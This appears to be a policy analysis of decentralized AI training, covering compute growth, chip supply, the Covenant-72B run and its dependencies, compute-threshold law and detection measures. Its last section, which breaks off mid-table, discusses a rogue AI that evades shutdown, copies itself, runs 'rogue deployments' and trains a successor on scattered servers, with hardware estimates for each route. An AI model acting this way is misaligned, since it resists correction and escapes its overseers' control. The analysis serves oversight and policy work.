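A training run that can survive losing several sites still needs enough chips at the remaining sites to be worth continuing. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much computing power decentralized projects could gather, and concluded that training at the scale of the largest models is probably feasible over the internet, but that these projects are unlikely to get enough chips to do it this decade. Some of the inputs to that analysis have changed a lot since then.

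### The gap to the largest runs

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest training runs of any kind were growing about 5-fold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and the time to close it would be

$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{gap})}{\ln(20/5)}$$

Epoch AI puts the gap at 1,000-fold and the catch-up time at five and a half years. A gap of exactly 1,000-fold would take only 5.0 years to close, but Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience 40B, and a gap of that size would take 5.4 years. The estimate also depends heavily on the growth rate. If the 600,000-fold increase took five full years, decentralized runs grew only 14-fold a year and would take about seven years to catch up.

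The gap between decentralized runs and the largest runs of any kind probably widened in 2026. Another 20-fold increase would have produced a decentralized run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of the year, but Covenant-72B, which still seems to be the largest, took only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and began in 2025. A mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run of any kind, though companies publish little about their newer models. If the largest runs have kept growing 5-fold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run of late 2026 took about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

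One year is a short time, and a single big project could change this assessment. The trillion-parameter model that Teutonic has promised would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 250 times as much as Covenant-72B, if every parameter were active and it were trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

Training a model with many parameters doesn't necessarily involve much compute. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes Macrocosmos's early pre-training run for a 100-billion-parameter model. The run reached about 65% of data-center speed, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralized run ever announced. But it used only 48 A100 chips, in five US data centers. At the 30% of theoretical speed that Cruz reports, those chips would need more than eight years to process 20 tokens per parameter. TAO Daily also reports that an A100 costs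 a participant $1.25 an hour, compared with $50 for a server with eight B200s. The server costs 40 times as much but is about 57 times as fast, so it is cheaper per FLOP.

The old growth rates also lead to an implausible end point. If both trends had continued until they met in 2031, each of the two runs would have taken about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An H100-equivalent that works for 100 days at 30% of its theoretical 8-bit speed performs

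$$1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.3 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

so the decentralized run would need nearly 600 million of them. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million in the whole world in December 2025. Even if the world's stock grew 2.6-fold every year until then, the run would take up about a fifth of it.

### Folding@home

Epoch AI's first comparison is with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers. At its peak, during the COVID pandemic, it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Over 100 days, that makes

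$$2.43 \times 10^{18} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is similar to what GPT-4 took, and about 40 times as much as Covenant-72B.

This estimate is generous to volunteer training. It assumes that every machine computes at full speed; at 30% of that speed, the total would be 6 × 10²⁴. Folding@home's machines also ran separate simulations and didn't have to hold a large model or exchange gradients. And the peak came during an emergency that prompted an unusual number of people to help.

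But the machines were slow by today's standards. Two million devices took part, according to *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a startup that is building a decentralized training network. Each device therefore contributed about 1.2 trillion operations per second on average. Together, they had the theoretical speed of about 1,200 H100s, or fewer than 70 of the servers used for Covenant-72B. The same number of people with modern gaming cards could provide far more computing power.

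Gensyn concedes that volunteers can supply only a limited amount of computing power, because they pay for their own hardware and electricity. It expects that paying contributors in cryptocurrency will overcome this limit.

### Bitcoin and Ethereum

Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will install if a network pays them. Epoch AI estimates that Bitcoin's mining equipment cost about $30 billion, based on the network's speed of 943 exahashes (quintillions of guesses) per second and one mining company's cost of $30 million per exahash. It puts the cost of the 1.1-gigawatt New Carlisle site at $35 billion, so $30 billion would buy a little under a gigawatt. It estimates that a site of that size could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

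Only the money carries over from Bitcoin mining to AI training. Bitcoin's chips can do only one calculation and are useless for AI, so the participants would have to buy everything again. They would also need a reason to do so, because a training network has to find someone who will pay for the model, whereas Bitcoin rewards miners automatically.

Bitcoin looks much larger when measured by electricity. The cost figure assumes 15 megawatts per exahash, or 14 gigawatts for the whole network. Miners can reuse some of that power for AI, but this tends to create more large data centers. Epoch AI expected Lake Mariner, a Bitcoin mining site in New York State, to have the computing power of 270,000 H100s by the end of October 2026.

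Epoch AI infers from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their current compute, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. Those durations fit 4-fold annual growth, the rate at which the gap with training in large data centers was closing. But the compute of decentralized runs was growing 20-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach the two limits after 1.3 and 2.8 years, well before catching up with large data centers.

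Gensyn also uses Bitcoin for comparison, putting its electricity use at 150 terawatt-hours a year, or 17 gigawatts on average. That was about a hundred times what a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs. Gensyn predicted that networks of this kind would continue to exceed AI data centers "multiple times over". But Colossus 2 alone now has about a fourteenth of Bitcoin's power, and the world's AI chips probably matched Bitcoin's power use by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the 16 million operating worldwide at the end of 2025 would need about 17 gigawatts.

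Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer match because people mined it on graphics cards until 2022. Gensyn says Ethereum mining used 70 terawatt-hours a year at its peak, on several million cards. These figures seem inconsistent. Seventy terawatt-hours a year is an average of 8 gigawatts. Spread over five million cards, that would be 1,600 watts each, several times what a gaming card draws. Either there were many more cards or the electricity figure is too high.

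### Who has the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's third comparison is with the total stock of 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest site at the time had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, which suggests a stock of around 41 million. Colossus 2 has 1,475,000, or about 3.6% of that. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, which is faster than the growth of the total stock.

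More than 95% of the world's AI computing power is outside the largest site, but most of it is in other large sites owned by a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI suggested that a significant fraction of the stock of AI chips could be idle for long periods, but gave no measurement. Later evidence suggests otherwise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that supply is tight and that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in 2026. Anthropic has rented a competitor's whole data center, Colossus 1. The cloud company CoreWeave earned roughly as much in 2025 as it would if customers used its chips 80% of the time, the rate Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes. Some chips surely sit idle at times, but anyone who wants to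 use them then has to outbid paying customers.

The stock figure covers only dedicated AI chips, so it understates the total by leaving out gaming cards. It also measures only theoretical 8-bit speed, so two collections of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ a lot in memory and in the links between chips, both of which matter for training.

### Home computers

Pluralis has come closest to using home hardware on a large scale. It says that for Node0 it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards around the world. In reinforcement learning tests by Song and colleagues, 76 RTX 5090 gaming cards replaced 10 H100s. At that ratio, even if all 1,700 cards were as fast as the RTX 5090, they would replace about 220 H100s.

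If two million people, as many as there were devices in Folding@home, each contributed an RTX 5090, the cards' combined computing power would equal that of about 260,000 H100s, enough raw speed for a training run larger than Grok 4's. But the card is expensive and has only 32 gigabytes of memory. The rule of 16 bytes per parameter limits each card to training 2 billion parameters, so a large model would have to be split over hundreds of homes. The largest models trained on home computers so far have around 8 billion parameters.

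### Small professional clusters

Companies, universities and small cloud providers have machines that suit low-bandwidth training much better, such as the eight-chip servers used for Covenant-72B.

The size of this pool is uncertain. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. The five largest owners hold 71% of them, xAI has another 550,000 and CoreWeave has 850,000, which leaves about 4.4 million. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the likely owners: dozens of smaller AI cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, businesses with their own chips, and research organizations. The 4.4 million also includes chips owned by Chinese companies, and somewhere between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

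Many of these chips are in sizable data centers, so 4.4 million is an upper limit on the total in small clusters. Training Covenant-72B used about 450 H100-equivalents at a time, roughly a ten-thousandth of that limit.

Rahman considers a run in which no site may have more than 16 H100-equivalents, slightly less than one B200 server. The replica penalty makes such a run grow faster than the model's compute. If S sites each hold one replica and the penalty is S^0.195, as in the estimate for 10,000 replicas, a run equivalent to C FLOP in a single data center needs

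$$S^{1-0.195} = \frac{C}{16 \times 5.1 \times 10^{21}}$$

sites for 100 days. The table compares this with the chips needed at a single site.

| Size of run | H100-equivalents at one site | Small sites | H100-equivalents at small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 3,900 | 900 | 15,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 97,000 | 50,000 | 800,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (late 2026, if the trend held) | 970,000 | 880,000 | 14 million |

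A run on the scale of GPT-4 would take only 0.3% of the 4.4 million chips in the pool. The same amount of computing could train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 46 trillion tokens, and a model of that size is small enough for each replica to fit on one server. Matching Grok 4 would take 18% of the pool and require extraordinary cooperation. The last run would need three times as many chips as the whole pool had at the end of 2025, and more than it is likely to have now.

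The replica penalty may be smaller for models this large, but the other assumptions are optimistic. Covenant-72B ran at about 20% of its chips' 16-bit speed, well below the 30% of 8-bit speed assumed in the table. In Rahman's model, a run on 625 sites loses about 85% of its efficiency, compared with 71% under this formula.

Memory is also a problem. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run the size of Grok 4's would suit a model with about 2 trillion parameters. One replica needs 33 terabytes of memory, or 23 B200 servers, so several small sites would have to split each replica and pass activations over the internet. Splitting replicas would lower the replica penalty but require compressing the activations.

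### Large cloud sites

The third source of computing power is the large data centers themselves, which rent out chips to many customers. They have the memory and networks to train any current model. According to Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than 40% of those in operation. The rest ran other companies' models, social media recommendation systems and much else.

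For anyone who can pay, renting chips is far easier than organizing 50,000 small sites. Renting the 97,000 H100-equivalents needed for a run like Grok 4's for 100 days would cost about $470 million at $2 per chip-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave's H100s in 2025. After the recent price increase, it would cost around $600 million. A customer could also divide the order among a few providers and lose little to the replica penalty. But the chips would be in large sites with known owners, so renting doesn't remove the dependence on large data centers.

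The share available to outsiders may also shrink. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic had 20% of the world's AI computing power and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years.

### The case for pooled machines

Jake Brukhman, whose firm invests in decentralized AI, predicts in the Fair Observer opinion piece *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that the combined computing power of a "swarm of participants" will exceed that of any data center. He cites Epoch AI's growth rates but doesn't mention that Epoch expects the growth to run into limits. He also writes that Pluralis trained its 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of graphics processors, but outside contributors supplied only 330 machines.

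The argument is most promising for a network like Ethereum's that pays people to train AI on their gaming cards. Suppose it attracted five million cards, all as fast as an RTX 5090, which is much faster than the cards Ethereum miners had. Together they would have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, nearly half that of Colossus 2, and could perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Each replica of the 2-trillion-parameter model from before would take about 1,000 cards, so the network would have 5,000 replicas. The penalty would then be a factor of about 5, leaving the equivalent of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is slightly more than Grok 4 took in 2025, and about an eighth of the extrapolated figure for late 2026.

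However, nobody knows how to train that model on those cards. If it had 100 layers, each layer would need the memory of about ten cards and would have to be split across the internet, which pipeline parallelism was meant to avoid. The model could instead be a mixture of experts, with different experts on different machines. Epoch AI mentions experiments of this kind, but this model would be far larger than any trained in a decentralized run so far.

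The cost advantage is also doubtful. Brukhman argues that home devices are already paid for and need no cooling. But five million RTX 5090s would draw up to 2.9 gigawatts, about five times what Colossus 2 would draw for the same computing power. At the $0.35 per card per hour that Song and colleagues paid, using the cards for 100 days would cost $4.2 billion. Matching the output of one H100 would cost about $2.66 an hour, roughly the 2026 price of renting one, before counting the replica penalty.

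Better methods won't necessarily help the scattered machines catch up, because large companies can use the same methods. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest cloud companies to adopt any innovation that improves on what they have, and to keep their lead. Google DeepMind (2026) already promotes Decoupled DiLoCo as a way to use spare chips wherever the company has them.

These figures therefore support Epoch AI's forecast that decentralized runs won't catch up with the frontier this decade. Epoch AI also expects that they won't fall too far behind, since better chips and training methods let a project do more with the same budget. A run on 900 small sites would be far behind the frontier in 2026, but it could produce a better model than GPT-4, because developers have learned since 2023 to train much better models with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

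## The control points that remain

A run on hundreds of small sites doesn't need a gigawatt power supply, but each site still needs chips, electricity and an internet connection. The run also needs somewhere to exchange files, software to coordinate the participants and, usually, a way to pay them. A government could put pressure on any of the companies or people who control these things.

Covenant-72B is a good worked example because its developers documented what it relied on. No authority appears to have tried to shut down a training run like this, so the speeds in the table are rough judgments.

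| Dependency | Who could interrupt it | How fast | How easily a run could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Makers, exporters and sellers | Months or years, since installed chips keep working | Easily for a few hundred chips, hardly at all for millions |
| Electricity | The utility or the data center's operator | Minutes, once someone has found the site | By moving to another building, in days or weeks |
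| Internet connection | The provider or the data center's operator | Minutes, once someone has found the site | With a second provider, in hours to weeks |
| Storage and relays | The company that runs the service | Minutes to hours | With another company's service, in about a day |
| Coordinating software | Whoever runs the coordinator | At once | In hours or days, if the participants agree on a successor |
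| Payment | The network's leaders, large token holders, exchanges | Hours for a price fall, weeks for a court order | Easily for a small run, with difficulty for one that costs billions |

### Chips

Training Covenant-72B used about 200 chips at a time, and an export ban is unlikely to keep that many from a determined buyer. Chip supply matters much more for larger runs. Scattered runs depend on chip suppliers even more than centralized runs do, because they waste computation and so need more chips. By the earlier estimate, matching Grok 4 would take about 800,000 H100-equivalents on small sites, compared with 97,000 at a single site.

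Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside a server. They point out that ultra-fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which puts those chips beyond the means of most buyers. Covenant-72B supports the suggestion, because its peers were connected over the internet but each still needed at least eight chips with a lot of memory and very fast links among them.

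### Electricity and internet connections

A utility can disconnect a building within minutes, but it has to know which building. A server that draws 14 kilowatts doesn't stand out in a commercial data center, and cutting off the whole building would affect every other customer in it. Many data centers also have backup generators, which could keep the server running. The data center's operator is in a better position to act, because it can disconnect a single customer and normally knows who pays the bill.

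The Covenant-72B training run had spare peers ready, so to stop it by disconnecting servers, an authority would have had to reach most of about two dozen of them at nearly the same time, possibly in several countries. The owner of a disconnected server could rent another elsewhere, download the current model and rejoin. At 16 bits per parameter, the model is 145 gigabytes and takes 39 minutes to download at 500 Mbps.

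An internet provider could act just as fast. But commercial data centers often have more than one provider, and a short outage does little harm to a run in which every peer works alone for 20 minutes at a time. A peer that goes offline misses a few rounds while the others continue.

### Cloudflare's storage

The scattered peers all exchanged their updates through one internet company, Cloudflare. Lidin and colleagues required each peer to upload its compressed update to its own account with R2, Cloudflare's file storage service. All participants could see where the files were, and the validator and the other peers downloaded them. Peers therefore never had to connect to one another directly, and Cloudflare's network delivered the files quickly.

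Cloudflare could also have interrupted the whole run by closing the accounts. Each peer would have finished its 30 inner steps and found nothing to download. An authority that wanted to interrupt the run this way wouldn't have needed to locate any servers. It could have found the accounts easily, because every participant could see them and anyone could join.

The interruption might not have lasted long. At 2 gigabytes per update, 24 peers produce about 50 gigabytes per round, which any large cloud storage company could handle. Switching companies would have required a software change and new accounts for the participants, which a well-prepared team could probably manage in a day. Every peer would still have its copy of the model. The authority would then have to persuade the next storage company, perhaps in another country.

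A training run can also do without a storage company. Pluralis built its training software on an earlier library, Hivemind, which stores data in a distributed hash table. Each participating machine holds some of the table's entries and can work out which machine to ask for any other entry, so no single company could be ordered to delete the table. Pluralis-8B still depended on Pluralis for the first and last parts of the model, though, so replacing one central service may leave others in place.

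### Who decides which updates count

The Covenant-72B project accepted training updates from strangers, so it needed a way to reject bad ones. It used Gauntlet, a scoring system introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, which also presented a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained by unvetted contributors.

The validator first checks quickly whether each peer is online and in step with the shared model. It then takes a sample of peers and measures how much each one's update improves the model on a small batch of text D. In simplified form, peer m's score is

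$$s_m(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \hat{\Delta}_m, D)$$

where L is the loss, θ the shared model and Δ̂ the compressed update. The validator computes this for text that it assigned to the peer and again for other text. Suppose the update lowers the loss by 0.003 on the assigned text and by 0.002 on the other text. The peer has probably done its work. If the improvement is larger on the other text, the peer gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's update. A running ranking evens out the luck of individual rounds, and the validator uses it to choose the updates that all peers will average.

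Whoever runs the validator therefore decides what the model learns from. If the validator stopped, the peers would no longer know which files to combine. They would be in much the same position as Google's learners without their synchronizer. A replacement wouldn't need much hardware, since one server can run the model, which is the validator's main job. Getting everyone to accept the replacement would be harder. If half the peers followed one validator and half another, they would train two different models.

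Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a design for its Psyche network in which the coordinator that keeps track of a training run is a smart contract, a program that a blockchain's many computers all execute. An authority therefore can't stop the coordinator by seizing one server. But Nous Research still approved the contributors to Consilience 40B, so it kept much of the control that the smart contract could in principle remove.

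### CrowdGPT

Many volunteer projects are much simpler. CrowdGPT, for example, is meant to train a shared model on people's own computers. Its server reportedly failed under a surge of users around December 2026, so heavy use alone can apparently interrupt this kind of project.

CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* gives the model's size as about 658 million parameters. (The same page also gives 502 million, but the listed dimensions add up to the larger number.) By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, training the model takes about 10.5 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on many gaming cards.

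Even a model this small can overwhelm a central server. A full copy at 16 bits per parameter is 1.3 gigabytes. If 10,000 users each sent one uncompressed update of that size, a server with a 1 Gbps connection would need 29 hours to receive them all. CrowdGPT may well compress its updates, but the load on a central server still grows with every new volunteer.

Restarting such a project elsewhere would be fairly easy. CrowdGPT released the model under a license that lets anyone reuse it, and the starting parameters are random numbers that anyone can regenerate and check. Another group could set up its own server, although it would need a saved copy of the trained model to avoid restarting training from scratch, and volunteers would have to learn the new address.

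### Payment and the break with Bittensor

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that hosts many AI projects, called subnets. The network creates new tokens and distributes them to the subnets, which use them to reward participants. These payments, called emissions, gave people a reason to contribute expensive servers. TAO Daily reported a price of $50 an hour for a server with eight B200s. At that price, 24.4 active peers cost about $29,000 a day, or $2.7 million over 91 days of training.

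On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the Bittensor network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports his reasons. Dare wrote that Bittensor had attracted developers and investors by promising that no single entity controls it, and that this promise was "a lie." Three people jointly hold the keys needed to upgrade the network. Dare said Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controls the three and makes changes whenever he likes.

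Steeves denied the specific charges the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he has no privileges beyond those of an ordinary token holder. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets, but said he did so because the subnets weren't running and were set to destroy nearly all their rewards instead of paying them out.

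| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments to Covenant's subnets. | He is unable to do that. His sales affected the payments in the same way as anyone's would. |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels. | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability. Dare remained a moderator. |
| He withdrew support for the subnets' infrastructure without consulting anyone. | He doesn't know what this refers to. |
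| He put pressure on the company with large, visible token sales during disputes. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and his position makes any sale visible. |

Steeves didn't respond to the broader claim that he controls the three key holders, and it is unclear from The Block's reports who is right. If Dare is right, a government trying to stop a run could cut off the subnet's payments by pressuring Steeves alone. If Steeves is right, it couldn't, but a large investor can still reduce a subnet's payments by selling tokens. Either way, three people hold the keys to upgrades, and a government could try to identify them and compel them to act.

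The dispute also lowered the price of Bittensor's main token, from $338 to $285 within two hours and to around $262 the next day. A peer that earns tokens but pays for its server in dollars can quickly start losing money after a 22% fall.

Covenant-72B was already finished, so the break didn't show what would have happened if the organizer had left during training. Dare said his team would continue its work outside Bittensor, and the subnet produced new models as Teutonic. Steeves predicted that the break would lead to the first subnets that run "headless". He also proposed a new form of ownership that would let investors shift their support to another team, or to a software agent, to manage a subnet. If that works, there may be no company like Covenant AI for a court to send an order to.

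Payment is easy to replace in a run of this size. INTELLECT-1 relied on servers contributed by companies and individuals, and a single wealthy sponsor could cover $2.7 million. But a decentralized run to match Grok 4 would cost about $3.8 billion, assuming 800,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour. It would be hard to move that much money without banks, exchanges or tax authorities noticing.

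### What the law counts

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and Rahman summarizes two of them. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to be transparent about their models, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million.

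Both thresholds count a run's total computation, wherever it takes place, so splitting the run among many sites doesn't exempt it. Covenant-72B's training computation was about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. The trillion-parameter model that Teutonic has promised would exceed both if it took the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated earlier.

A decentralized training run should be more likely to cross a compute threshold than a centralized run that produces an equally good model, because the operations it wastes presumably count too. Matching GPT-4 in one data center takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. By the earlier estimate, matching it across 900 small sites would take about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

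But each of those sites would perform less than a hundredth of the threshold amount, so the law would apply to the run, but the authorities might not know it existed. Kryś and colleagues think that checks on cloud customers, monitoring of workloads and mechanisms built into chips could together reveal a divided run. They describe work on these measures as preliminary and too slow.

Decentralized runs can also make it unclear who has to report. Covenant AI would be the obvious party to report its own run, since it designed the model, chose the data and published the result. In a network with no central organization, the duty might fall on whoever wrote the software, on all the contributors, or in practice on nobody.

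### The case against thresholds

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should not rely on such thresholds. As the price of computation falls, a fixed threshold covers more developers, so the government has to keep raising it to spare startups. Meanwhile, developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. Ball gives the example of GPT-4, which models with 8 billion parameters matched on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. A rising threshold will therefore miss models as capable as those it once covered.

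Ball adds that some models become more capable by reasoning for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training computation doesn't capture. He thought SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would probably not have covered OpenAI's first reasoning models, even though it was meant to regulate the next generation of the most advanced models.

Ball thought decentralized training adds to the problem because it lets developers hide the scale of their work. He was thinking mainly of proposals to make data centers identify customers who rent enough computing power for a large run. If a rule applies only above a certain size at each facility, evaders also know what size to stay below. Ball wasn't worried that the leading American companies would do this, and he doubted that training would ever resemble Folding@home. He still considered thresholds a reasonable way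 to identify the few largest developers for the next couple of years.

His argument is persuasive about what a threshold measures, since computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but less persuasive against controlling computing power in general. A threshold works only if developers report their runs or inspectors notice them, whereas a shortage of chips limits a developer even when no one is watching. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls on chips to remain relevant for the foreseeable future.

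Ball's point about efficiency also applies to chip controls, but over a longer period. If developers need fewer chips every year to reach a given level of ability, a chip shortage only delays them. Ball concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which they don't control AI development. He compares attempts to control it to the War on Drugs, arguing that they would push the work out of sight.

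### Registries, whistleblowers and inspections

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that large training runs on small sites are feasible, but that their cost rises steeply with scale. He concludes that authorities could still detect such runs if they combined chip registries with whistleblower programs, inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how these measures would work under an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI:

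- Chip registry: at the start, the participating countries would locate and begin tracking a very large share of the existing AI chips, which would leave few for a secret run.
- Whistleblowers: the agreement would reward and protect people who report secret training. A run with many sites needs technicians to set up and maintain each one, and any of them could report it.
- Challenge inspections: the United States or China could demand to inspect a suspicious site. Evidence found there might lead to the rest of the network.

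MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a secret run would survive these measures. But MIRI wrote the proposed agreement, so it has a stake in showing that countries could enforce it, and its assessment assumes that the United States and China cooperate and find most of the chips first. Chips have been hard to track so far. The highest estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China is more than five times the lowest.

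The value of a registry depends on how complete it is. If the world has about 41 million H100-equivalents and a registry covers 95% of them, about 2 million are unregistered. An organization that could obtain 800,000 of those could match Grok 4's training run using small sites. If the registry covers 99%, about 410,000 are unregistered, which is too few to match that run on small sites. They would be enough in one large data center, but satellites and electricity records could reveal it. A run the size of GPT-4's would need only 15,000 H100-equivalents across small sites, so the registry would have to cover more than 99.96% to rule one out.

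Chips could help keep a registry up to date by reporting roughly where they are. In one scheme, a chip uses a secret key to sign replies to a server at a known location. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 km away, based on the speed of light in fiber. Nobody has to visit the chip, and its exact address stays private. The scheme fails if someone extracts the key.

Inspectors would also need to know what registered chips are doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes research on a program that recognizes training from a chip's power and memory use, without reading the data on it. It also describes a device that would record encrypted copies of all data entering or leaving a data center, so that auditors could later check the owner's claims. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a similar mix of audits, tamper-resistant software records, hardware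 mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers.

Of these measures, whistleblower protection is the easiest to introduce, since it needs no new technology, as MIRI points out. It also works better against a scattered run than against a single building. If each site has an independent 1% chance of producing a report during the run, the chance that none of 900 sites does so is

$$0.99^{900} \approx 0.0001$$

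or about one in 8,000. With 20 sites, it is 82%. The 1% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the people at each site know that they are part of something illegal. Somebody who has merely rented out a server may have nothing to report.

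## What scattered computing would give a rogue AI

Whistleblower programs and inspections target training runs that people organize. Another concern is a rogue AI, one that keeps computing against its developers' wishes. Suppose it has a copy of its own parameters and controls some machines, but authorities can disconnect any large data center. It could try to use the remaining machines to run copies of itself, improve itself through further training, or train a larger successor.

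For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected these deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies could leave the study without public notice, which weakens it as an audit.

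Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that an AI that can copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. How much harm it could do depends partly on how much hardware it needs for each of its possible goals. The table assumes a model whose parameters take up a terabyte, which Barnett gives as the approximate size of the top open models.

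| Goal | Hardware needed in one place | Traffic between sites | What low-bandwidth methods change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | One or two servers per copy | None required | Nothing |
| Reinforcement learning | About 25 servers for the trainer | Gigabytes per new version | They make it practical over the internet |
| Training a successor | One server per replica, for a small model | Compressed updates | They make it possible at all |

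### Running copies

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. One server with eight B200 chips has enough memory for a terabyte of parameters, as do two servers with eight H100s each when used together.

The copies can work independently, so DiLoCo and its successors make no difference here. A model can also run across several machines that are each too small to hold it. Petals, a system that splits a model over the internet, produced up to 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, according to Alexander Long of Pluralis in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. That is roughly as fast as people read, but slow for an agent with a lot of work to do.

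Shutting off large data centers would limit how many copies of a rogue AI could run, but it wouldn't stop all of them. Working in pairs, 1,000 eight-H100 servers could run 500 copies of a terabyte-sized model. At the same 16 H100s per copy, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could run more than 100,000. Each copy can handle several tasks at once, so 500 copies could still do a lot of work.

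Cutting the power doesn't erase a model either, and Barnett writes that nobody knows how to verify that every saved copy is gone.

*Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small deployments may together use as much computation as one large one, even if none of them is big enough to detect. For such cases, it relies instead on controls built into the chips. Running copies of an AI is also becoming easier at a faster rate than training one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

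### Improving through further training

Scattered machines are well suited to the generating part of reinforcement learning, and the trainer can keep them up to date by sending only the parameters that changed. Kryś and colleagues expect post-training to adapt particularly well to distributed and decentralized setups.

The trainer is the harder part. If the terabyte holds a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, the trainer needs 25 eight-H100 servers, which together draw about 255 kilowatts and need fast links between them. An AI that controlled only single servers in different places would have to split the trainer across them over the internet, which remains untested at that size.

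Smaller changes to a model require less computing. Petals also supports training adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behavior without altering its original parameters. The AI could also skip training and let its copies reason for longer on each problem. Barnett notes that if reaching dangerous capabilities this way takes a lot of computation, it may only be feasible on large clusters, which authorities can monitor.

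It's hard to say how much a rogue AI would gain from more reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 barely improved on a base model that had already been through a lot of it, and an AI from a leading company probably would have too. A lack of suitable tasks and reliable scoring could hold it back as much as a lack of chips.

### A successor trained on 1,000 servers

Low-bandwidth methods make the most difference in pre-training a new model. Without them, 1,000 servers on ordinary internet connections would spend nearly all their time waiting for one another.

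Suppose that the rogue AI controls 1,000 scattered servers with eight H100s each, and that nobody disturbs them for 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, the servers perform

$$8{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

If each server holds one replica, the rough rule for the replica penalty gives a factor of 1,000^0.195, or about 3.9. The run would then be worth

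$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{25}}{3.9} \approx 7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

in a single data center. The table compares this with other runs.

| Training run | FLOP | Compared with the example |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/15 |
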